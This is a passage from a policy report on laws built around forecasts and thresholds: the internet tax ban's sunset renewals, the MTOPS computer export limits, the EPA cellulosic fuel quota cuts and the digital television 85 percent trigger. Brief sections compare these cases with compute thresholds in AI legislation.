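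The estimate for 2012 depended heavily on those assumptions. Bruce and colleagues started with $3.9 trillion of electronic sales and estimated that about 18 percent were taxable, which produced $45.9 billion of tax due. They expected states to collect three-quarters of it, leaving a loss of $11.4 billion. Slides that Fox presented in 2013, published by the Federation of Tax Administrators (2013), contain almost the same figure for 2012. That figure is also based on the assumption that states would collect about three-quarters of the tax, so the agreement doesn't show that the forecast was right.

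These forecasts never became part of the act, but the two tax questions kept coming up together in Congress. In 2016 supporters of a bill on online sales tax held up the permanent ban, hoping to pass both together. They relented after the Senate's majority leader promised action later that year, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Full, permanent Internet access tax ban approved*.

In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court overruled *Quill*, so a state can now require a seller with no premises there to collect its sales tax. The majority cited the growth of online commerce since 1992. The dissenters would have left the change to Congress, which had been free to make it for 26 years. The decision left the ban on access taxes in place.

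### What an expiry date is supposed to do

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, gives the main theoretical case for laws like the 1998 act. A legislature that must vote again to keep a policy decides in stages, and Gersen expects three benefits from this:

- Lawmakers know more at the second vote than at the first, so they are more likely to correct a mistake.
- Public alarm about a new risk has time to fade before lawmakers commit themselves for good.
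- Lobbyists who will need another vote in a few years have more reason to tell the truth, because lawmakers can punish them for misleading claims.

Alexander Hamilton made this argument when he defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He said the limit would force Congress to debate the army again, and that the debate would alert the public to any abuse.

Gersen also shows why an industry would prefer a permanent law. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to the industry, which values a benefit one year away at a fraction δ of the same benefit today. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10*v*, while a three-year law is worth *v* + 0.9*v* + 0.81*v*, or 2.71*v*. The difference shrinks as the industry becomes more confident of renewal, but an industry that is unsure of renewal has a strong reason to keep lobbying for permanence.

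Gersen adds that a second vote is most useful when lawmakers were very uncertain at the first, and that it achieves little if they pay less attention to a law because it is temporary. But Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

The tax ban gives each of them some support. When Congress extended the ban in 2004 and 2007, it also amended the act after learning how states were reading it and how the technology had changed. The other six extensions mainly moved the expiration date. Most of those six came after the cost to the states had grown, when a review would have been more valuable.

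American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale in the late 1970s, when many put expiry dates on their regulatory agencies. Gersen writes that the reviews took a lot of staff time and legislators saw few benefits. One critic he cites guessed that the only rules abolished were trivial ones that legislators would have repealed anyway. A study described by the Mercatus Center concluded that state legislatures use the reviews mainly to bargain with agencies. Later statistical work is more favourable. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds the most consistent gains from sunsets on agencies, though the gains vary a good deal between states. Quandt also warns that the dates become "symbolic deadlines" without a credible threat of expiry.

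### When a sunset clause prompts a real review

The threat of expiry has to be believable. The internet tax ban lapsed in November 2003, but Congress restored it 13 months later and backdated it to the day it had lapsed. A state that had used the lapse to introduce an access tax would have gained little, so nobody had much reason to fear later expiry dates.

Someone with influence also has to want a different result. State governments lost money under the ban and opposed making it permanent, which helps explain why the 2004 and 2007 renewals were so heavily debated. A law will probably be renewed more easily if the people bearing its costs don't know they are bearing them.

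Lawmakers need fresh evidence before a temporary law expires. The GAO's studies were ready more than a year before the 2007 deadline. The 1998 commission also had a deadline, but it lacked money and started late, and its voting rule let a minority block even factual findings.

Finally, renewal needs its own vote. Congress put the extension into a law that kept the government open, so a member who wanted to reconsider the ban would have had to oppose the whole law. A term of several years also helps, because nobody can learn much about a tax policy in 11 days. But that is too long to wait if the law contains a technical limit that ordinary products can exceed within months.

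## Computer export controls: a performance threshold overtaken by ordinary machines

In November 1997 Congress passed a statute requiring exporters to notify the government before sending China, Russia, India or certain other countries a computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Less than two years later, Apple began selling a desktop computer that exceeded the limit. President Clinton had already decided to raise it, but the statute delayed every increase by 180 days.

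### Why governments measured computers

A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon, break codes or track submarines. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep such technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s almost every computer bound for a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study, found few cases during the Cold War in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a fast Western machine.

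Personal computers were too small, cheap and numerous to control. In January 1985 the department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT, and concentrated on the most powerful machines. Japan had become a serious rival supplier by then, and the American and Japanese governments had agreed in 1984 to control sales together. At first they listed about ten machines by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary.

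In 1988 Congress required the department to publish a definition of a supercomputer, and in 1990 CoCom adopted a standard formula for computer performance. The formula uses a computer's hardware specification to calculate the most operations it could perform in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles, and gives the result in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States and Japan agreed in 1991 to require security safeguards for computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more, and they raised the limit to 1,500 in early 1994. In early 1993, a Silicon Graphics employee had complained to President Clinton that her company's workstations already exceeded the 195 MTOPS limit.

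### The Stanford forecast of 1995

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments asked the Stanford team where the limit should be. Goodman and colleagues looked for a lower and an upper bound. Computers below the lower bound are so small, common and widely resold that no government can track them at a tolerable cost. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military work that those computers cannot do. A limit between the two covers computers that governments can control and that would help an enemy, and the policy has no basis if no such range exists.

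They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled two years after its launch, once dealers had distributed it around the world, but conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models. Important military uses clustered at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 7,000 would probably last through 1996.

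Goodman and colleagues had little faith in detailed projections more than a year ahead and advised the government to repeat the review every year. They wrote that earlier reviews had tended to happen only after industry had built up enough pressure.

New rules that took effect in January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies, which needed no licence, to states such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Without a licence, civilian buyers there could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers machines of up to 2,000. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

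*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, criticized both the study and the government's use of it. The auditors found no data to support the conclusion that computers below the lower bound were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The Stanford team had examined only American military uses, although the departments had asked what other countries could do with the machines. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration relaxed the limits without analysing the threat. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the change.

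The auditors were right about the missing threat analysis. Their case against the lower bound is weaker, because much of their evidence concerned foreign suppliers. They found that countries in tier 3 could not readily buy a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from a non-American company without restrictions. The Stanford forecast was mainly about American machines being diverted through dealers, which could happen even if no foreign company made one. Seventeen computers, for example, went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that a Hong Kong dealer allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military institute. A few cases do not show that control had become impossible, and China returned the Sun computer.

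GAO also asked why the government had set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, when the Stanford team thought exports of computers below 4,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled. Officials could not explain the number, but Congress put it into law.

### The limit in the 1998 defense act

The U.S. Congress wrote the 2,000-MTOPS threshold into *Public Law 105–85* (1997), the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. The part on computers contains no findings or explicit predictions, but Congress assumed that a machine at that level would remain unusual enough to justify individual attention, and that the limit could safely stay the same for six months after the president decided it was too low.

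The procedure worked like this:

1. An exporter notified the Commerce Department of a planned sale to a tier 3 country, whether the buyer was military or civilian.
2. The department passed the notice to four other agencies within 24 hours.
3. If any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Otherwise the sale could go ahead.

A speaker at a 1999 U.S. House hearing defended the provision by arguing that it only gave the government a chance to look at certain sales.

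Congress let the president set a new level after consulting the agencies, but he first had to send four congressional committees a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, every significant military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level could take effect 180 days after he sent the report.

The Commerce Department had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. The president could raise the threshold for notices but not this one. In October 1999, Congress corrected this by tying the threshold for checks to the threshold for notices.

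### Apple's desktop and the rising limit

The White House announced on July 1, 1999, that the threshold for notices would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), Clinton sent Congress the report on July 26, which started the 180 days. Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on August 31. TechJunkie rates the 450-megahertz model at 2,775 MTOPS, above the old threshold and far below the new one.

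Apple used this to advertise a personal computer "classified as a weapon by the US government", as Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* recalls. For a civilian buyer in China, the statute required Apple to give notice and wait up to ten days, and to get a licence only if an agency objected. That was milder than the ban described in both the advertisement and Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. Still, individual notices and inspections made little sense for a desktop computer.

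The table compares the limits for tier 3 countries with the performance of machines from the same period. The limits come mainly from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the figures for servers in 1996 and 1997 are Stanford forecasts.

| Announced | Limit for tier 3, in MTOPS | In force | Machines of the time, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | February 1994 | Some workstations above 195 by early 1993 |
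| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | January 1996 | Widely sold servers, 1996: about 4,800 |
| November 1997 | Notice above 2,000 for all buyers | After Commerce issued rules in February 1998 | Widely sold servers, 1997: about 7,600 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military and notices, 12,300 civilian | Civilian limit in 1999, the rest in January 2000 | Power Mac G4, 1999: 2,775 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 notices, 20,000 civilian | August 2000 | – |
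| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fully in fiscal 2001 | – |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 2001 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | One Intel Itanium chip: 6,500; a server with 32 of them: about 190,000 |

The waiting period soon caused the increases to overlap. Clinton announced the August 2000 increase 16 days after the previous one took effect. The 180-day wait for the August increase would have run until late February 2001, but he announced the next increase on January 10. Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, as the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows, but only for reports submitted afterward.

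### What a delay costs

If the performance of ordinary computers doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/18</sup> in *t* months. The table applies this growth rate to a machine that starts at the 2,000-MTOPS limit.

| Delay | Growth | Equivalent new machine |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (about 2 months) | 1.08 times | 2,160 MTOPS |
| 180 days (about 6 months) | 1.26 times | 2,520 MTOPS |
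| Two years between reviews | 2.52 times | 5,040 MTOPS |
| Two years plus 180 days | 3.17 times | 6,350 MTOPS |

Computers get about a quarter faster during the 180-day waiting period alone. If officials also review the limit only every two years, each new limit has to be about 3.2 times the speed of the machines they want to leave uncontrolled, or it will cover those machines before the next increase takes effect.

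The first increase came 26 months after the 2,000-MTOPS limit was enacted. At the assumed pace, computers would have become 2.7 times as fast in that time, and the government raised the limit to 3.25 times its original level. This increase would have been enough if the limit had been realistic in 1997, but by the Stanford estimate it was already less than half the level governments could control.

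Shortening the wait to 60 days cut the drift during the wait from 26 percent to 8 percent. More frequent reviews helped more. In July 1999 the administration said it would review the levels every six months, according to the Arms Control Association. With reviews every six months and a 60-day wait, a limit needs a margin of only about 36 percent.

### The limit that rose too far

After 2000 the limit rose much faster than computer performance. It went from 2,000 MTOPS in November 1997 to 190,000 in March 2002, a 95-fold increase, while doubling every 18 months would have raised it about sevenfold. Officials had stopped basing the limit on a single processor and were trying to anticipate servers with dozens of processors.

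The Bush administration chose 190,000 because it expected companies to sell large numbers of servers with 32 Itanium processors in early 2002. The president's report to Congress named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors contacted all ten that spring, only Unisys was making such a server. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because they saw too little software and too small a market. A market research firm recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

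This forecast was too early, and it came from the industry that wanted the higher limit. Commerce Department officials told the auditors that they had not commissioned a formal study of foreign supply because companies had made their case informally. The companies had warned that foreign competitors would take the Chinese market, but Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. The department received 16 licence applications that year for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

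The report also largely ignored two of the three subjects that Congress had specified. It contained little on military uses and nothing on what China or Russia might gain, although computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The limit still rose. Congress had required a report and a delay but had not assigned anyone to reject a poor report. Congress could have stopped an increase only by passing another law.

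The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but defended the decision. It argued that controls on large computers no longer worked because buyers could now link small ones together.

### Linked computers and a new formula

The MTOPS formula rated individual computers and could not rate a network. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The ratings of between 16 and 32 of those desktops added up to that of the most powerful machine an exporter could send to China without a licence, and nobody could stop a foreign laboratory from buying that many.

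Buyers could also import a single server below the limit and upgrade it later, because some models accepted extra processor boards without the manufacturer's help. In 1998, GAO asked agencies for evidence that countries of concern had done this in violation of the rules, and the agencies had none.

Linked computers are not always a good substitute. They suit problems that divide into many independent parts but do badly when the processors must constantly exchange results, because the connections between them are slow. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine, and the auditors add that home-made clusters are harder to run and less reliable. The State Department therefore overstated its case, but the MTOPS formula was still flawed, because two systems with the same rating could differ greatly in capability. Goodman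 and colleagues had pointed this out in 1995, when they listed memory, connection speed and physical size among the things the formula left out.

In three reports in 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board called for an end to the measure. Clinton recommended in January 2001 that his successor ask Congress to repeal the statutory requirements. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

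Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, agreed on a replacement formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005. The Commerce Department adopted it on April 24, 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The formula measures how fast a computer can add and multiply numbers at least 64 bits long, which is arithmetic common in scientific work. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, and a teraflop is a trillion such operations a second. It was a more relevant measure of scientific computing, but it was still a single figure for theoretical speed, and critics objected that it merely replaced one speed limit with another.

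Congress did not update the statute to match. Counsel Stack's copy still sets the limit at 2,000 MTOPS or whatever level the president has chosen since. In June 2017, eleven years after the Commerce Department abandoned the unit, the president delegated writing the required reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

### The case for a simple number

The formula's designers knew it was crude. CoCom's members wanted a measure that officials could calculate quickly for any type of computer, regardless of its software. A test based on real programs would have been more accurate for those programs but less useful for others. Goodman and colleagues thought MTOPS worked about as well as any single measure could, as long as officials used it to pick out sales for closer inspection. Unlike the secret list of named machines, a published number also let exporters know in advance which rules applied.

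The controls probably slowed some weapons programmes. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market in the late 1990s, so the US government had real influence over who could buy a large machine. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on test explosions, because China had test data for simulations. A country building a simple first weapon could manage with personal computers.

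The commercial cost of the controls appears to have been modest by the end. American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, while applications for licences to export computer equipment, technology and software there totalled about $35 million in fiscal 2004. These figures exclude sales that companies never attempted.

The controls also encouraged India to build its own supercomputers. In 1986 an American Cray machine arrived at India's weather bureau under safeguards so strict that other scientists could not use it. Indian engineers then combined processors anyone could buy and in 1992 introduced the Param 8600. By 1995 India had installed more than 30 Param systems at home and abroad, including in Russia.

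### How far the comparison with AI goes

The compute thresholds in AI laws have a similar weakness, because they use an amount of computing as a proxy for a danger that is harder to measure. Goodman and colleagues warned that a better algorithm could sharply reduce the computing power needed for a military task. Better training methods can likewise let a developer produce a capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may miss it. Anyone who can revise the threshold needs independent evidence, which the Commerce Department did not have in 2001.

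MTOPS, however, measured the speed of one machine, while a training threshold counts all the operations used to make a model, on however many chips, so a developer cannot get under it by linking cheap processors together. The legal consequences also differ. An export control is meant to keep a product away from certain buyers, and it fails once they can get an equivalent elsewhere. A training threshold determines which developers have duties such as testing or reporting, and a domestic developer can still perform those duties when a foreign company offers a similar model.

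## Cellulosic fuel and digital television: laws with a built-in correction

Congress let the president raise the computer export limit, but the statute didn't require him to do so when the number became outdated. In two other laws, Congress decided in advance what would happen if its forecast failed. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 requires an agency to cut the cellulosic fuel quota whenever it expects producers to fall short. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 required television stations to stop analog broadcasts at the end of 2006, but let them delay where too few households were ready for digital signals. The fuel provision is still in use, but Congress repealed the television provision before any station could rely on it.

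### Sixteen billion gallons by 2022

Cellulosic biofuel comes from the fibrous parts of plants, such as switchgrass and farm waste, rather than from corn starch. To qualify under the act, the fuel must produce at least 60 percent less greenhouse gas over its life cycle than the gasoline or diesel sold in 2005.

In 2005 Congress required 250 million gallons of cellulosic fuel a year from 2013. The *Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007* brought that amount forward to 2011, as part of a quota that rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022, an average increase of about 53 percent a year. Yet in 2007 nobody was producing the fuel on a commercial scale, according to Judge Williams in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

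The enacted text included this forecast as a table of yearly volumes that refiners and importers had to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) found little analysis of how Congress had arrived at the numbers. Supporters had argued that raw material was plentiful and that the technology was close to commercial use. Others had doubted that anyone could build enough production plants in time.

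### The yearly cut and the reset

Congress gave the job of correcting the quota to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The procedure, now in the U.S. Code, had four steps:

1. By October 31, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, sent EPA an estimate of the next year's sales.
2. By November 30, EPA projected the next year's production, basing its figure on that estimate.
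3. If the projection was below the quota, EPA had to cut the quota to match. It could also cut the larger quotas for advanced biofuels and for all renewable fuel, by the same amount or less.
4. After a cut, EPA had to sell credits that refiners could use in place of the fuel, up to the amount of the reduced quota.

A credit cost either 25 cents or $3.00 minus the average wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline, whichever was higher. The 25 cents and the $3.00 were adjusted for inflation. If gasoline cost $2.20, for example, a credit cost 80 cents, and a gallon of gasoline and a credit together cost $3.00. A refiner therefore had little reason to pay much more than $3.00 for a gallon of cellulosic fuel. The actual price of a credit fell from $1.56 in 2010 to $0.42 in 2013.

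Under the act's general waiver, EPA "may" reduce any of the fuel quotas if they would cause severe harm or if supply is inadequate. The waiver for cellulosic fuel uses "shall", which makes reductions under it mandatory.

Congress also prepared for the possibility that the whole schedule was wrong. If EPA cut a quota by at least 20 percent two years in a row, or by at least 50 percent in a single year, it had to issue a rule within one year to change the quotas for all later years. In setting the new quotas, EPA had to consider expected production, the environment, energy security and the cost to consumers, among other things. The rule could not change quotas for any year before 2016.

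That restriction mattered because the first cut, for 2010, was 93.5 percent. The cellulosic schedule met the condition for a reset immediately, but EPA could only keep cutting it one year at a time. According to a later Congressional Research Service report on the waivers, *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, EPA used the reset in July 2022 for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 quotas, the last three in the table. By then, 2020 and 2021 were already over.

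The table below compares the quotas with producers' output, measured as the gallons they registered with EPA. The figures are in millions of gallons, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol, and come from the 2015 Congressional Research Service report.

| Year | Quota in the act | EPA's revised quota | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 (a court struck it down) | 0.02 |
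| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 (proposed) | 33.4 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 106 (proposed) | 49.6 by late July |

The act called for 3.6 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel from 2010 to 2014, but producers registered about 34 million, less than 1 percent. The Congressional Research Service blames the shortfall mainly on technical problems and a recession that reduced demand for energy.

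EPA settled the 2013 figure in May 2014 and proposed the 2014 figure in June 2015, in both cases after the year had ended, so the close match in those years doesn't show that its forecasting had improved. The late figures were fair to refiners, who no longer had to buy fuel that did not exist. But fuel producers deciding whether to build a plant and refiners planning their purchases needed to know the quota beforehand.

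### A forecaster with a preference

EPA's first projections were much too high. In 2011 producers registered no cellulosic fuel under the new rules. Refiners and importers spent roughly $4.8 million that year on credits that excused them from using the fuel, buying about 4.2 million credits at $1.13 each.

The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, challenged the 2012 projection in court. EIA had estimated 6.9 million gallons and EPA 8.65 million, or 10.45 million after the adjustment for energy content. EIA assumed that a new plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied more on the start-up dates that plant owners gave. EPA also wrote that it had balanced the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and it feared that a low figure would depress the market for the fuel.

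In January 2013 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia struck down the projection because EPA had not taken "neutral aim at accuracy". Congress had asked for a "projected volume", which the court read as a prediction of what would happen. Judge Williams, writing for the court, rejected the institute's other objections to the projection. EPA did not have to copy EIA's estimate, since Congress would otherwise have had no reason to ask EPA for its own figure. EPA could also use information from fuel producers, despite their poor record, because there was hardly anyone else to ask.

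The court faulted EPA for choosing a method whose expected overestimate was larger than its expected underestimate. Suppose a plant has an 80 percent chance of producing nothing next year and a 20 percent chance of producing 10 million gallons. A projection of 2 million gallons is neutral. It has an 80 percent chance of being 2 million too high and a 20 percent chance of being 8 million too low, so the expected overestimate and the expected underestimate are both 1.6 million. A projection of 5 million has an expected overestimate of 4 million and an expected underestimate of only 1 million.

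Refiners can lose even under the neutral projection, which in this example is too high four years out of five. Neutrality only prevents the forecaster from deliberately increasing that risk.

EPA answered that Congress had created the program to encourage new fuels. Courts had upheld rules that required manufacturers to meet standards beyond existing technology, as long as the agency could explain how they might do it. Williams replied that those rules put pressure on the companies that could develop the technology. He said EPA's policy would instead fine refiners, the customers of cellulosic fuel producers, if the producers failed, even though refiners could do little to help them succeed.

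EPA was right that a projection that sets a quota also affects demand, so a low one might discourage production. But EPA had already set generous quotas for 2010 and 2011, and output in both years was zero, so a lack of demand from refiners was evidently not the main obstacle.

The case also shows how judges can review a forecast that a legislature has ordered an agency to make. In *Turner*, the Supreme Court deferred to a prediction that Congress had made itself, and asked only whether it was reasonable at the time. In the fuel case, the judges could compare EPA's method with the instructions Congress gave it and with the results the method produced. Biofuel companies argued that the oil industry had sued too late, because EPA had used the same method a year earlier. The court disagreed because a method of prediction can look more arbitrary the longer an agency keeps using it, so EPA's failure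 in 2011 was evidence against its projection for 2012.

EIA had no stated wish to promote the industry, but its estimates were still far too high. It projected 5.0 million gallons for 2010, 3.9 million for 2011 and 6.9 million for 2012, and almost nothing was produced in those years. EIA drew much of its information from the same plant owners.

The court let EPA keep the full 2012 quota for advanced biofuels, even though cellulosic fuel would fall about 490 million gallons short of its share. EPA expected imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel to fill the gap. The correction could therefore change which advanced biofuels refiners had to buy without reducing the total amount.

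### The gas that filled the quota

Cellulosic fuel output rose from 0.8 million gallons in 2013 to 33.4 million in 2014, mostly because of a rule change. In July 2014 EPA approved new ways of making the fuel, and producers began to register compressed and liquefied natural gas from renewable sources. These two fuels made up 97.5 percent of the 2014 total. Without them, output would have been about 0.83 million gallons, almost the same as in 2013.

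The change had a basis in the act, which defined cellulosic biofuel by its raw material and emissions, did not require it to be a liquid, and listed gas from landfills and sewage among the advanced biofuels. This broad definition allowed the program to include a fuel that was ready sooner than the ones supporters had talked about in 2007. It also made the totals misleading, because the figures for 2014 were not proof that factories had learned to turn switchgrass into ethanol.

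Some members of Congress objected. A 2015 Senate bill would have excluded compressed and liquefied gas and tied the quota to actual production. It did not become law, and neither did earlier bills to repeal the fuel program or change how EPA made its projections.

The table of quotas ended in 2022, and EPA now sets the volumes itself. Congress told it to choose cellulosic quotas on the assumption that it would not need to cut them later, and to publish each rule at least 14 months before the first year it covered. EPA issued its rule for 2023 to 2025 in July 2023, about 20 months late. EPA projected 1.09 billion gallons' worth of credits for 2024, but expected production again fell short. EPA (2025) cut the 2024 quota in a rule published in July 2025, six months after the year ended.

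EPA had refused to make a similar cut for 2023, partly because credits were left over from 2022. The refiners' trade group AFPM (2024) argued that the agency had to cut the quota, since under the act it "shall" do so. The text doesn't clearly settle the dispute, because Congress required any cut to be made by the November before each year and did not specify what should happen if the shortfall appeared later.

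### Analog television and the 85 percent trigger

Digital broadcasting can carry a sharper picture, or several programs at once, on the frequencies that one analog channel needs, but older television sets could not receive it. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave about 1,600 existing stations a second channel each, so that they could broadcast both kinds of signal while viewers bought new equipment. Each station would later give one channel back. The government planned to auction some of the returned frequencies and reserve others for police, fire and other emergency services.

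The FCC had set a target of 2006 for ending analog broadcasts. The U.S. Congress' *Balanced Budget Act of 1997* (1997) put the date into law by barring analog licences from running past December 31, 2006. But it also required the FCC to extend the date for any station that asked, if one of three conditions held in the station's market:

- An affiliate of one of the four largest networks was not yet broadcasting digitally, although it had made a diligent effort.
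- Converter boxes, which let an old set show digital signals, were not generally available.
- At least 15 percent of households had no digital set or converter box, and did not subscribe to a cable or satellite service that carried the local stations' digital channels.

People usually call the third condition the 85 percent trigger, though the number 85 does not appear in it. More than 85 percent of households had to be ready, because a station could still get an extension at exactly 85 percent.

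Congress was confident enough to order the FCC to finish auctioning the recovered frequencies by September 30, 2002, more than four years before stations had to give them up. A company bidding in 2002 could not have known when it would be able to use the frequencies.

In 1999 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that the 85 percent goal was unlikely to be met by 2006, according to RCR Wireless' *CBO Forecasts Digital TV Will Be Delayed*. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2002) reached the same conclusion for many markets. By October 2002 only about 43 percent of commercial stations were broadcasting digitally, though all should have started by May. In a survey for GAO, 40 percent of respondents had never heard of the change to digital television. Industry figures cited by the Congressional Research Service show that about half of American households owned a digital television by the end of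 2007, a year after the original date.

### Why analog television might never have ended

The extension had no time limit, which was a larger problem than the slow start, since a slow start alone would only have delayed the change. Stations could keep two channels for as long as enough viewers were unprepared, and they had little reason to end the extension because the second channel was valuable. The FCC had estimated that the frequencies for digital television were worth between $11 billion and $70 billion.

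Viewers had little reason to hurry either, because an old set worked well as long as analog broadcasts continued. Few people bought digital sets while there was little to watch on them, and networks and cable companies saw little point in offering more digital programs to so few viewers. The trigger was supposed to end analog broadcasts once the public was ready, but continuing them until then removed one of the main reasons for viewers to switch.

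The households were also hard to count. More than two-thirds of Americans received television by cable, but a cable customer without digital equipment counted toward the test only if the cable company carried a digital channel from every local station that broadcast one. Cable companies did not want to use scarce capacity on channels that often duplicated the analog ones. In late 2002, five years after the law passed, the FCC was still deciding how to interpret the test.

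In 2004 the FCC's Media Bureau circulated a plan to change which households counted toward the 85 percent. Households with analog sets would count if their cable or satellite company converted digital signals for them. The plan would have moved the deadline to 2009. Broadcasters opposed it, partly because it would have removed a reason to buy digital sets. They also warned that people who relied on an antenna, many of them poor, would lose service unless they bought new equipment.

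An earlier FCC rule, which began requiring digital tuners in new television sets in 2002, had a similar effect. GAO noted that the rule would help to reach the threshold largely because cable and satellite customers who bought such a set would count toward it, even if they never used the tuner.

A survey by the auditors in the mid-2000s found that about 21 million households, or 19 percent, relied entirely on an antenna for television. Even with a generous count, up to 15 percent of a market's households could have lost their signal once the market passed the threshold, and the 1997 law gave them no help. A speaker opening a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2005 criticized the law for this.

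### A fixed date, moved once

By then Congress had stronger reasons to act. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, had asked for more frequencies for emergency services, and budget committees wanted the auction money. Lawmakers also had the example of Berlin, which had switched to digital television in 2003. GAO attributed the switch's success to public education, subsidies for poorer households and a near-term shut-off date that people knew about.

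The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which the president signed in February 2006, deleted all three grounds for an extension. It also replaced the old date with February 17, 2009, for full-power stations. The House had proposed the end of 2008, and the Senate had proposed April 2009.

The act also let each household request two $40 coupons toward converter boxes, which officials expected to cost $50 to $60 each. Congress set aside $990 million for the program, or up to $1.5 billion if needed. It expected to recover far more from the auction, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would raise about $12.5 billion.

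Congress postponed the date once, to later in 2009, and full-power stations ended their analog broadcasts that year. The postponement required another law, and the new date was also fixed.

This history does not show that a date works better than a trigger, because the circumstances also changed. Congress chose the second date with eight more years of evidence, when digital sets were getting much cheaper, and set it only three years ahead. It also paid for the equipment that the 1997 law had left households to buy. A fixed date of 2006, with no exceptions and no coupons, would probably have cut off millions of viewers or forced Congress to postpone it.

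### Who had to act, and who gained from waiting

Both laws required an agency to make the correction, but the effects were very different. Each cut in the cellulosic fuel quota relieved refiners of an impossible demand but left the program in place, with a new quota to set the following year. Extensions of the digital television deadline would have left the frequencies with the stations, and no one was obliged to get the remaining households ready for the switch.

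Refiners also had a reason to enforce the fuel correction, because they lost money when EPA's projection was too high. The act gave EPA a specific duty that they could cite in court. In television, if an extension met the law's conditions, fire departments waiting for radio channels and others harmed by the delay could not challenge it merely because of that harm. They had to persuade Congress to change the law.

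Fuel was easier to measure because producers registered each gallon with EPA, but the agency still changed the total greatly in 2014 by approving new kinds of fuel. In television, the FCC had to decide whether a household counted as ready for digital television if it subscribed to cable, owned several sets, or had a digital tuner it never used. A trigger proposed for an AI law would have the same problem if officials could reach or avoid it by redefining what they measured.

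One advantage of the television trigger was that it needed no forecast once it was in place. Officials would have counted households as they were, whereas EPA had to predict production before the year began and was often wrong. But someone neutral still had to do the counting, because the FCC wanted the frequencies back and stations wanted to keep them, so each side had a reason to prefer a particular definition.

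The yearly cuts to the fuel quota also made a failed schedule tolerable, which reduced the pressure on Congress to reconsider it. Refiners could meet a quota of 6 million gallons with credits, but if they had been required to buy 250 million gallons of a fuel that did not exist, they would have gone to Congress immediately. The reset should have replaced the schedule much earlier, but the ban on changes before 2016 and EPA's delay left the original numbers in the act for most of its life.

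Both corrections also applied only if the technology arrived later than forecast. EPA could lower the cellulosic quota for the coming year but could not raise it if production boomed. Stations could keep their analog licences past 2006 but did not have to surrender them sooner if viewers switched quickly.

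## Frontier AI laws in the United States: findings, thresholds and update powers

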